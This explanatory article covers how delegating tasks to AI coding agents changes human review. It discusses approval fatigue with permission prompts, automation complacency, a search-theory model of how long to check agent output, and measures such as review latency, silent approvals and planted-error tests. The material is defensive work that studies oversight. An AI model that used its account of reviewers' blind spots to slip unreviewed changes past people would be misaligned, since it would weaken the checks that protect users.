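# How delegating work to AI agents changes human review and error detection

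## What it means to review an AI agent's work

An AI agent is a software system, now almost always built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little or no human input between them. It can use tools to search files, run commands, edit documents and test its own output before returning it. Delegation means giving an agent a whole task, which leaves the person to instruct it and check the result. People who delegate therefore spend more of their day judging work they did not do. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether people judge this work well, and whether they continue to do so after months of mostly good results.

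The change has gone furthest in programming. Code-completion tools, which came before agents, proposed the next few lines while the programmer typed. The programmer accepted, changed or rejected each suggestion, so checking kept pace with writing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a different process with agents. The programmer sets a goal, and the agent plans the changes, edits the files, runs the code and its tests, and tries again if something fails. The result may be hundreds of lines across a dozen files, and the programmer may not have seen any of them being written.

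In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly distinguish chatbots, which return one output per query, from agents, whose intermediate steps accumulate faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. They add that an agent's user must both get their own work done and supervise the system for harm. These two jobs conflict whenever a check delays the work.

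Agents have spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the tool's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### One task, from instruction to release

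Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to let customers download their old invoices. She describes the feature in a paragraph and asks a coding agent to build it. She and her colleagues then have several chances to catch a mistake before customers start using the feature.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers delegate work to AI agents on their own projects and asked each to draw the steps. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots: the human plans, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the outcome. The developers' drawings differed from this account in two ways relevant to checking. They showed review of the finished work as a separate stage, whereas Sheridan had counted it as part of monitoring. They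 also included a stage called Wait, in which the agent was running and the developers were not watching, which one participant spent doing other work or on YouTube.

Agents can draft a plan for the person to approve before they write any code, which gives the person a first chance to catch mistakes. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests that people read the plans, although a user who rejects one may have changed their mind rather than found an error. One developer told Park and colleagues that a plan cannot capture everything the developer intends, that the agent guesses the rest, and that the guesses become visible only at review. For example, the shop's plan might say "add a download page for invoices" without specifying which customer may download which invoice.

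While working, an agent may show a permission prompt, which is a request for approval before it takes a single action, such as installing a software library or reading a file that holds the database password. Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of the prompts. That number is hard to interpret alone, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of those. Anthropic also published it while arguing for a replacement for the prompts. Still, many users had already stopped answering prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them. On August 14, 2026, the company began making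 an automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, so many users now see few prompts.

The developer can also interrupt without waiting for a prompt. Of the 203 agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Watching is better for catching mistakes like these than for noticing what the agent has left out. For example, someone following along will probably notice if the agent starts reorganising the shop's whole order database.

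When the agent finishes, it can open a pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase, submitted for review before being merged into the main version. According to *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer sees a description and discussion of the change, its history, the results of automated tests, and a diff, which displays every altered line. In code review, someone, usually a colleague, examines the change and can comment on particular lines, ask for revisions or approve it.

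It is no longer obvious who counts as a reviewer. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, which covers the company's own coding agent, says that where a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who delegated the task does not count, and another reviewer must also approve. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, that lets administrators count Copilot's own approval towards the required number. Where an administrator has turned it on, an approved pull request may not have been reviewed by a human.

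An error that passes review and reaches use is called an escaped defect. In the shop's case, a customer changes one digit in a web address and sees a stranger's invoice. Somebody then has to trace the fault, repair it and perhaps write to the people whose details leaked, which takes far more work than commenting on a pull request would have. Some escaped defects are never found, so a count of the known ones understates the total.

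Checking an agent's work at one point does not replace checking it at another. If the agent reads a password file, the diff may not show it, and then even a careful code review will miss it. Developers who review code carefully also don't seem to be more careful about approving actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Each group had only about a hundred people, so the difference could easily be chance.

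### Looking, looking closely, and catching the error

Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override the behaviour of an automated system. The European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of this kind for high-risk systems. The term "oversight" combines three separate questions about a piece of work: whether a human looked at it, how closely they looked, and whether they caught its errors.

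In the invoice page example, one colleague might approve the pull request after forty seconds because the tests pass. Another might read every line and leave six comments about naming and layout. Both may miss that the code never checks who owns the invoice. A third colleague, who has fixed this sort of leak before, might spot the missing check right away and finish in five minutes. Approvals, comments and time spent would therefore be poor measures of how well each reviewer protected the customer's privacy.

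Close reading is also hard to sustain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

Dissanayake and colleagues divide oversight into effective, behavioural and perceived oversight. Effective oversight means the reviewer found the defect and dealt with it. Behavioural oversight covers what an observer could record, such as inspecting code or running extra tests. Perceived oversight is the reviewer's own estimate of how carefully and successfully they checked. It needs a separate category because it is mostly what surveys measure. A developer who reports reviewing most code carefully is giving a self-assessment, which may not match the number of errors that got through.

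### The older worry about automation

Engineers and psychologists faced this difficulty decades before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where a machine ran normal operations and a human stood by. She observed that designers may automate because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they did not know how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching for faults and taking over when one appears.

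Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect people to be bad at monitoring an automated process and taking over from it. Skill fades without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may make the process oscillate when they take over. Operators also need time to learn what the plant is currently doing, and manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. She doubted the classic remedy of requiring operators to keep a log, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are".

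Her most awkward point was that the owner installs a control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. When the system takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

A reviewer can leave a pull request until tomorrow, run the code or write a new test, so the half-hour limit applies more to watching an agent work than to reading its finished diff. The loss of skill applies more directly to AI agents. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Similarly, many developers who now review agents' code learned to judge code by writing it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of agents erodes the abilities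 that oversight needs, but theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's findings and does not itself follow any reviewer over time.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, and a share that switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently regardless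 of the routine's reliability.

That last result matters for anyone who starts a second agent while waiting for the first. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, ties complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

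Related research examines automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice. The experiment in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people handling the same events with and without an automated aid. The aid caused omission errors that people working without it did not make, but people with the aid did modestly better on all the events where it worked correctly. A tool can therefore make its users worse at catching its mistakes and still improve their overall results, depending on how often it is wrong and how much harm each mistake does.

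### The question, and why software supplies most of the evidence

Half-hour sessions cannot show how delegating every working day affects a person. For AI agents, the question is whether the same worker, reviewing outputs of the same quality, catches fewer errors after months of delegating.

Oversight erosion occurs when a reviewer's ability or effort to catch errors falls over time and better outputs do not justify the fall. Showing it requires evidence that the same worker catches fewer errors over time in output of the same quality. The worker must be the same because late adopters may differ from early enthusiasts, so the average reviewer could get worse without any individual changing. The quality must be the same because agents improve. A developer who reports fewer faults in a newer agent's work may simply have fewer to find, and checking that work less can be sensible. The measure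 must be errors caught because reviewers can write fewer comments and spend less time without letting any fault through. Automation complacency means checking less than the system's true error rate and the stakes justify, whether or not checking has declined.

Most of the evidence comes from software, partly because agents do much of their work there. In an analysis of usage early in 2026, Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took with tools through its public programming interface, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Programming also leaves unusually good records. A pull request preserves what changed, who commented on which line, who approved and when, so a researcher can compare the same reviewer's work in different months. Code can also be run, and Dissanayake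 and colleagues chose programming for their experiment partly because they could test objectively whether an agent's output was correct.

Programmers have automated tests, a custom of reading one another's work, and an easy way to restore yesterday's version. Few other occupations have any of these supports. A lawyer who asks an agent for a memo may read it alone, edit it and send it on without leaving a record of which citations she looked up, and two competent colleagues might disagree about whether the memo was right. People without these supports might miss more errors than programmers do, or they might check more carefully because they lack them, and it is impossible to tell which from software records.

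## When checking less is sensible and when it is a mistake

Suppose the developer at the online shop spent twelve minutes checking each of the agent's changes in January and spends less than one minute in June. If one change in ten had a serious mistake in January and only one in a hundred does in June, she may be checking about as much as she should in both months. To tell whether she has become careless, her manager would need to know how often the agent is wrong, how long its mistakes take to find, and how much harm they do if nobody finds them.

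*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) combines these quantities in a model of how long a worker should spend checking. A worker has calibrated trust in the agent if they check as much as the true error rate and the seriousness of an error justify. The model is too simple to use for planning a working day, but it shows what a justified fall in checking would look like.

### How long a check should last

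The model borrows from search theory, which Bernard Koopman and his colleagues developed for the US Navy's war against submarines in the 1940s. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, lists later uses, including the hunt for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966. Koopman assumed that with each further minute of steady searching, the chance of still having missed the target shrinks by the same proportion. Lijo treats a defect in an agent's output as the target:

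chance of finding the defect in V minutes = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect when one exists. If κ is 5 minutes, a 5-minute check finds 63% of defects, a 10-minute check 86% and a 15-minute check 95%.

A defect that the worker finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later, so finding it saves c − R. If a share q of outputs are defective, the first minute of checking saves about q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. Checking is worth starting only if that exceeds the minute it takes, which is true when q is above

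q† = κ/(c − R)

Each further minute finds less than the one before. The worker should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute, which happens after

κ ln(q/q†) minutes

where ln is the natural logarithm. If q is below q†, the worker should not check at all.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an escaped defect takes 600 minutes, or ten hours, to put right. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. For agents with different error rates, the formulas give these results:

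| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped defects per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

In the last column, the same number of mistakes reach customers whether the agent's error rate is 1% or 10%. This is because the worker stops checking when the remaining risk is too low to justify another minute, and that level of risk is the same for both agents. The better agent saves checking time instead. Escaped defects fall only when the error rate drops below q† and checking stops altogether. A company that buys a better agent to reduce escaped defects may therefore get only faster work, even if all its reviewers behave sensibly.

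The catch rate, the share of defective outputs that the reviewer finds, falls from 92% to 15% as the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. So even a steep fall in the catch rate can be sensible if the agent has improved.

Making outputs easier to check reduces escaped defects. If better tests halved κ to 2.5 minutes, q† and the number of defects that escape from an agent with a 10% error rate would also halve. The best checking time would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9.

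### Misjudging the agent

So far the worker has known the agent's error rate. Suppose instead that they believe the agent makes mistakes m times less often than it does. If they still check a little, m times as many defects escape as would with calibrated trust. Lijo shows that the average loss per output, including the later clean-up, is

κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes

If the developer believes the agent is wrong 1% of the time but the actual rate is 10%, m is 10. She saves about 12 minutes per change, so she looks more productive. But 85 defects per 1,000 changes now escape instead of 8.5, and the overall loss averages 33.5 minutes per change. Lijo's title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

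A smaller misjudgement, such as over-trusting by a factor of two, loses only 1.5 minutes per output. Under-trusting by a factor of ten loses 7 minutes, about a fifth as much as over-trusting by the same factor. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) finds a similar asymmetry in a model where workers divide limited effort among projects. Workers who overrate an AI can withdraw so much effort that, over some range, improving the AI reduces total output. Workers who underrate it still benefit from improvements, but more slowly.

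A worker can learn the error rate by auditing outputs thoroughly, but this takes many audits. After 50 audits without a defect, the worker can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 5.8%, almost seven times the threshold in the example. Showing that it is below 0.85% takes 352 audits without a defect, a run that an agent exactly at the threshold would produce only one time in twenty. Someone who delegates five tasks a day would need about 70 working days, and a single defect would raise the number of audits needed. Ordinary reviews are a poor substitute for these audits because a ten-minute check misses 14% of defects.

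The number of clean audits needed depends heavily on the stakes. If an escaped defect wasted one hour instead of ten, q† would be 10% and 29 clean audits would be enough. A few weeks of clean audits could then justify no longer checking a minor internal tool, but not code that handles customers' invoices. Audit results also apply only to similar tasks, and a new version of the agent makes earlier results less informative.

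### When there is too much to review

In the model, workers can check for as long as it is worthwhile, but real reviewers have limited hours. If agents double the number of changes and nobody adds reviewing time, the average review might fall from 10 minutes to 5. With κ at 5 minutes, the catch rate falls from 86% to 63%, even though the reviewer is as skilled and as suspicious as before. Each defect is 2.7 times as likely to escape. Since there are also twice as many changes, the number of escaped defects rises more than fivefold if the error rate stays the same.

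Five minutes may still be enough if the agent makes few errors. At a 2% error rate, the best checking time in Lijo's example is 4.3 minutes, so the old ten-minute reviews were longer than necessary.

More errors can get through even when reviewers become more accurate, if the number of outputs grows enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

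Search theory also applies to reviewers who are short of time. Koopman (1957) considered how best to divide a limited search among many places, and Lijo's model is the special case of a single place. The searcher should look only where the target is likely enough to be. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes for two changes with equal stakes, one with a 10% chance of a defect and the other with a 1% chance. If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer should spend all ten minutes on the riskier change. A fall in review coverage, the share of outputs that at least one human reviews, can therefore be sensible too.

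### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, a version of Anthropic's Claude. It checked short briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' accounts. Lijo had put one wrong figure into some of the briefs, and the reviewer could look up lines in the original accounts. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

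When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more on average as the rate rose. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine figures, although the formula implies a gradual increase. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or above, it checked all nine figures every time. A full check found every error, so the test could not show whether escaped defects stay constant as an agent improves.

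Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong when 30% were. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When it was told the true rate, no wrong figures got through. Using the time values in the instructions, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the harm came entirely from checking too little. Warning it to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

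Lijo says the experiment is not direct evidence about people. The reviewer had exact costs in its instructions and mostly acted on them. People rarely have these numbers and instead judge an agent from experience, perhaps while tired or in a hurry.

### What the model leaves out

The model allows one important defect per output, but a pull request that changes a dozen files may contain several. A reviewer who finds one might learn something about the others. For example, a developer who notices that the invoice page never checks who owns the invoice should probably examine the other pages for the same mistake. In the model, the worker chooses the length of the check in advance. Lijo also tried a version in which the worker stops at the first defect. In that version, escaped defects rise slightly as the agent improves, from 0.60% of outputs when its error rate is 30% to 0.84% when it is 2%.

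The model also assumes exponential detection, meaning that an undiscovered defect is as likely to turn up in the twentieth minute as in the first. This is doubtful for code, because a reviewer may spot a misspelled label at once but read the same lines all afternoon without noticing a fault that appears only when two customers pay simultaneously. When Lijo tried detection curves where defects become harder or easier to find over time, the formula for the best checking time failed and the escape rate no longer stayed constant. However, Lijo proves that for any detection curve, over-trust never makes the work slower or reduces escaped defects.

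I would worry most about treating κ as fixed.

*Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. A defect may therefore take longer to find when the agent makes fewer of them. Suppose that κ doubles to 10 minutes as the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. Then q† rises to 1.7%, which is above the agent's error rate, so checking is no longer worthwhile. As a result, 10 defects per 1,000 outputs reach customers instead of 8.5, even though the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes.

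Bainbridge expected people who only monitor to lose skill, which would also raise κ. If κ doubled while the error rate stayed at 10%, the best checking time would rise from 12 minutes to 18, and twice as many defects would escape despite the longer check. A reviewer who takes longer therefore isn't necessarily catching as much as before.

### When someone else pays for the error

The figure c includes everyone's time, but the person checking may lose little of it. If a faulty change leaks invoices, the developer might lose an hour while support staff and colleagues lose nine. If she considers only her own hour, c is 60 minutes and her threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. She then has no reason to check an agent that is wrong one time in ten. Not checking saves her about 13 minutes per change, but it raises the average total time lost from about 18 minutes to 60. This is automation complacency,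 even though she knows exactly how reliable the agent is.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict with a worker who decides whether to delegate and how hard to verify. Because the worker and the institution weigh benefits and drawbacks differently, a rational worker can delegate too much and check too little for the institution's purposes. A tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can also move a worker from doing the task by hand to delegating it entirely, so a sudden drop in checking need not mean a sudden change in attitude.

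*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that motivating workers to check by paying them for correct work becomes more expensive as the AI improves, if the firm can see whether the final output is right but not how carefully the worker checked. When the AI is wrong once in a thousand outputs, a worker who never checks earns almost the same bonus as one who always does. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the minimum pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated pay rules based only on accuracy can slow this growth, but the necessary pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

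Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that a firm may rationally delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures without human checks, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Harder oversight is a serious problem only when rare errors do great harm. If a missed defect wastes 1,000 hours, Lijo's formula still gives 24 minutes of checking at a 1% error rate. When errors do little harm, the firm should often let the checking stop.

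Who makes the final decision matters too. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a person and an AI that both look for the best project. The person makes less effort as the AI becomes more capable, and less still when the AI has the final say, because the person's findings then matter only if the AI has found nothing. If the person's effort falls quickly enough as the AI improves, the firm does better with a less reliable AI. The person in the model investigates options before a decision instead of checking finished output, so the result applies to reviewers only by analogy.

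### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea on people. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested numeracy, so he could score the recruiters' decisions. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told them how accurate their recommendations were. Recruiters earned up to $20 extra for accuracy.

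Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on an application. Those with the weaker (75%) AI spent about 10 seconds longer, while those with the better (85%) AI spent about as long as those without any. The two AI groups did not differ significantly in the number of clicks, another measure of effort, or in the share of correct decisions, which was about 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point scale that also took their confidence into account, but the difference was borderline statistically significant.

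Dell'Acqua concludes that people with better AI "fall asleep at the wheel". But recruiters with AI that was 85% accurate did not spend noticeably less time than those without AI, so the result could equally mean that the weaker AI made people slow down. People whose trust was well calibrated would also spend less time when the AI was more accurate.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters who used the 85% AI would have scored about ten percentage points higher if they had accepted all its recommendations. More independent judgement might therefore have made their results worse. Dell'Acqua excludes this possibility in his theoretical model by assuming that a person who makes an effort always reaches the right answer. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in their wording as well as their percentages. He doubts that the difference in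 accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

Recruiters with the weaker AI also sped up, from about 33 seconds per application in the first half of the scored task to 28 in the second, without becoming less accurate. The whole task took about an hour, so this is weak evidence about what happens over months of delegation.

### Telling calibrated trust from complacency

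The models suggest several observations that could separate the two:

| Situation | Calibrated trust | Complacency |
|---|---|---|
| The agent improves | Checking falls, but escaped defects stay about constant or fall | Checking falls by more than the improvement justifies, and more defects escape than should |
| The agent's error rate and the stakes stay the same | Checking stays about the same | Checking is too low from the start, or falls |
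| The agent gets worse | Checking rises once the worker has evidence of it | Checking stays low |
| An error would be unusually costly | The worker checks more | The worker checks too little for the extra cost |
| The worker learns the true error rate | Little changes | Checking rises, if over-trust was the cause |

The last row can also help identify why someone checks too little. Accurate information about the agent's error rate should help a worwho overrates the agent. It would do little for the developer who bears a tenth of the cost. She would check more only if she bore a larger share or her employer rewarded checking. An overloaded reviewer may know the error rate and care about the consequences, but still need more time or fewer changes to review.

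All these comparisons require an estimate of how often the agent is wrong, which is difficult because some defects are never found. Planting errors in the output helps because the experimenter then knows how many there are to find. But a low catch rate on planted errors does not by itself show complacency. In Lijo's example, a worker with calibrated trust in an agent with a 1% error rate would miss 85% of the planted errors.

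## How review and error detection can be measured

Planting errors takes preparation and carries some risk, so most studies of delegation rely on records that reviewers produce in their normal work, such as approvals, comments and timestamps. These records are easy to collect and can cover thousands of people for years. But they show what reviewers did, not which errors they caught, and all of them can change even when reviewers are as vigilant as before.

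### Who reviewed and what they wrote

Review coverage limits the catch rate. If humans review 70% of changes and defects are spread evenly, they can catch at most 70% of the defects. Coverage is a poor guide to how far the actual catch rate falls below that limit, since, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, having an overseer present does not make oversight reliable. Coverage can also fall without anyone becoming less vigilant, for example when a company stops requiring human review of spelling corrections.

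Measures of human review must also exclude automated reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where bots produced about 38% of the review records. Counting bots as reviewers would have made review coverage seem to rise as the company automated its reviews.

He and colleagues also separate substantive reviews, which include a written comment from a human, from silent approvals, which do not. A reviewer may approve silently after reading the code carefully and finding nothing wrong, or after talking with the author in person. An approval with the comment "looks good" counts as substantive.

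The measured change in silent approvals also depends on the denominator. At this company, silent approvals stayed at about 50% of all pull requests, but the typical reviewer gave about twice as many of them per month, because each reviewer had more pull requests to handle. Among pull requests that a human reviewed, the share without a written comment rose from just over half to about 70%, because substantive reviews became rarer.

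Comments per review is a finer measure, but an equally careful human will write fewer comments if the agent makes fewer mistakes or an automated reviewer has already pointed them out. Reviewers may also explain less to an agent than to a junior colleague who would learn from the explanation. Analysing the wording of comments doesn't help much. In the open-source reviews that *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) examines, the median comment was 11 words long and about a quarter had five words or fewer. Reviewers also had different habits, with some writing mostly about naming and others about tests or documentation.

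### Waiting time and reading time

Review latency is the time from a change's submission to the end of its review. If a change arrives at 10 a.m. and the reviewer opens it at 3 p.m., reads for six minutes and approves it, the latency is 5 hours and 6 minutes. If a backlog keeps her from opening it until 10 a.m. the next day, the latency rises to 24 hours and 6 minutes, although she still reads for six minutes.

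In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that as reviewers gained experience with agents' pull requests, median latency rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours and reviewers left fewer comments. The researchers infer that pull requests spent longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time inspecting them. This is plausible, but they had no record of reading time.

He and colleagues divide the process into coding, pickup and review lead. Pickup runs from submission to the first response from a human other than the author. If bot responses counted, one posted within seconds would make pickup look almost instant. Review lead runs from that first human response until someone merges or closes the pull request, so it includes time when the author is revising the code or nobody is working on it.

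Meta (2022) measures waiting and reading separately. "Time In Review" covers the periods when a change is waiting for a reviewer to act, and "Eyeball Time" is the total time reviewers spend looking at the change. The company wanted to shorten Time In Review without encouraging reviewers to approve changes unread, which would reduce Eyeball Time.

Review speed and care can change independently. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at Meta involving 12,500 code authors. When an author had asked a whole team for a review, the system sometimes also assigned one named person. This cut time in review by 11.6%, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers rushed. If they had measured only latency, they might have mistaken the faster reviews for less careful ones.

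Even viewing time is imperfect, because a reviewer can leave the page open during lunch or read the code in her own editor, where the review tool doesn't record it. Laboratory researchers can avoid this by recording the screen. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) uses net review time, which excludes breaks, and "defect lifetime", the time from opening the pull request to writing a comment that correctly identifies the defect. Defect lifetime is close to κ, which in Lijo's model is the average time needed to find a defect. However, it can be measured only for defects that someone found, so the average leaves out the hardest ones.

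Reading time can also fall for good reasons, such as better tests that make defects quicker to find.

### Why approvals rise when an agent improves

A hypothetical reviewer always catches 80% of defective outputs and wrongly rejects or flags 5% of sound ones (her false alarm rate). At first, 200 of every 1,000 outputs are defective. She approves 40 of those by mistake, along with 760 of the 800 sound outputs, so her approval rate is 80%.

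The agent then improves until only 50 outputs in 1,000 are defective. The reviewer now approves 10 defective outputs and about 903 of the 950 sound ones. Her approval rate has risen to 91%, although she is just as good at catching errors as before.

If the agent had not improved and the reviewer's false alarm rate had stayed the same, she would reach 91% approvals only if her catch rate had fallen from 80% to 24%. Someone who sees only the approval rate cannot tell an unchanged reviewer from one who misses about three-quarters of the defects. They would also need to know how many outputs were defective, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of this.

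The approval rate also depends on whether comments count as decisions. Of the first half of the reviews that Yu and colleagues analysed, 30% were approvals, 11% were requests for changes, and the rest were comments. If a reviewer comments twice before approving each pull request, only a third of her reviews are approvals. Her approval rate would rise if she approved pull requests in fewer rounds, even if she accepted the same code.

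### Interruptions, edits and later repairs

An interruption shows that a person noticed something they wanted to change while the agent was working. Interruptions become rarer if the agent makes fewer mistakes, or if the user stops watching and reviews the finished work instead. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. For example, if each step has a 1% chance of needing an interruption, a careful user will interrupt about 10% of ten-step tasks and 39% of fifty-step tasks. Comparing interruptions per step corrects for task length, but only if the steps remain similar.

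Researchers can also measure how much someone edits an agent's draft before using it. This is useful for office work, where there may be no pull request. But a lawyer might rewrite half a memo to suit her style and leave in a citation to a case that does not exist. Another might find the false citation and tell the agent to replace it, so the correction isn't recorded as her edit. As with comments, a better draft needs fewer edits.

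Later repairs provide evidence about errors that review missed. He and colleagues counted reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, and checked whether authors submitted bug fixes to the same repository within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written code. They could not tell whether a fix touched the same files, and they warn that neither measure captures all defects. If a customer discovers the invoice leak after four months, the fix will fall outside both periods.

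Reverts also depend on someone noticing the problem. If developers became less attentive before and after release, reverts could fall while escaped defects rose. Better monitoring after release could increase reverts. The share of changes that are reverts also falls if agents add many trivial changes, even if serious mistakes remain as common as before.

A blind audit avoids much of this. In the studies that Lijo proposes, an independent auditor examines finished work without knowing whether the worker used AI. Auditors can also help estimate the catch rate by checking approved outputs. Suppose reviewers correctly reject 80 defective outputs and approve 910 others. An auditor examines 200 of the approved outputs at random and finds 4 defects. That suggests about 18 defects among all 910, and a catch rate of 80 out of 98, or 82%. Because the auditor found only four defects, the 95% confidence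 interval is wide, from about 64% to 94%. The auditor will also miss some defects, which raises the estimated catch rate.

### What reviewers report and where they look

Researchers can easily ask reviewers in any occupation how carefully they check, but reviewers may not know what they missed. When participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to fix a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

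Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared each person's ratings across tasks. Participants gave higher ratings on tasks where they spent longer than usual, but those who generally gave high ratings did not check more than those who generally gave low ones. Surveying the same people repeatedly may therefore reveal more than comparing different people, although a person's idea of "thorough" could change after months of working with an agent.

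Eye tracking records where people look and for how long, but not whether they understand the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers who said they reviewed AI-labelled code more carefully did look at it for longer, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length. The similar jump length is the paper's evidence that they were no more thorough, but it is a weak measure of thoroughness because rereading a difficult line could produce the same jumps.

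Dissanayake and colleagues found no reliable sign of successful checking in gaze or pulse, but participants spent 10.8 minutes on the task when they recognised the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect after finding it.

### How to run a planted-error test

A planted error is one that someone deliberately puts into an output to see whether the reviewer catches it. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with tests of what overseers actually do, which take far more resources. Planting errors is a test of what overseers do, and it directly measures the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

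The errors should resemble mistakes the agent really makes, so a company could start with defects that past reviews missed. The catch rate depends heavily on how difficult the errors are. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. If a test used equal numbers of these two kinds of defect, the overall catch rate would be about 42%. If four-fifths were the harder kind, it would be about 21%, even though the reviewers had not changed. The organiser should therefore draw the errors for each period at random from the same pool, and should not show a reviewer the same error twice.

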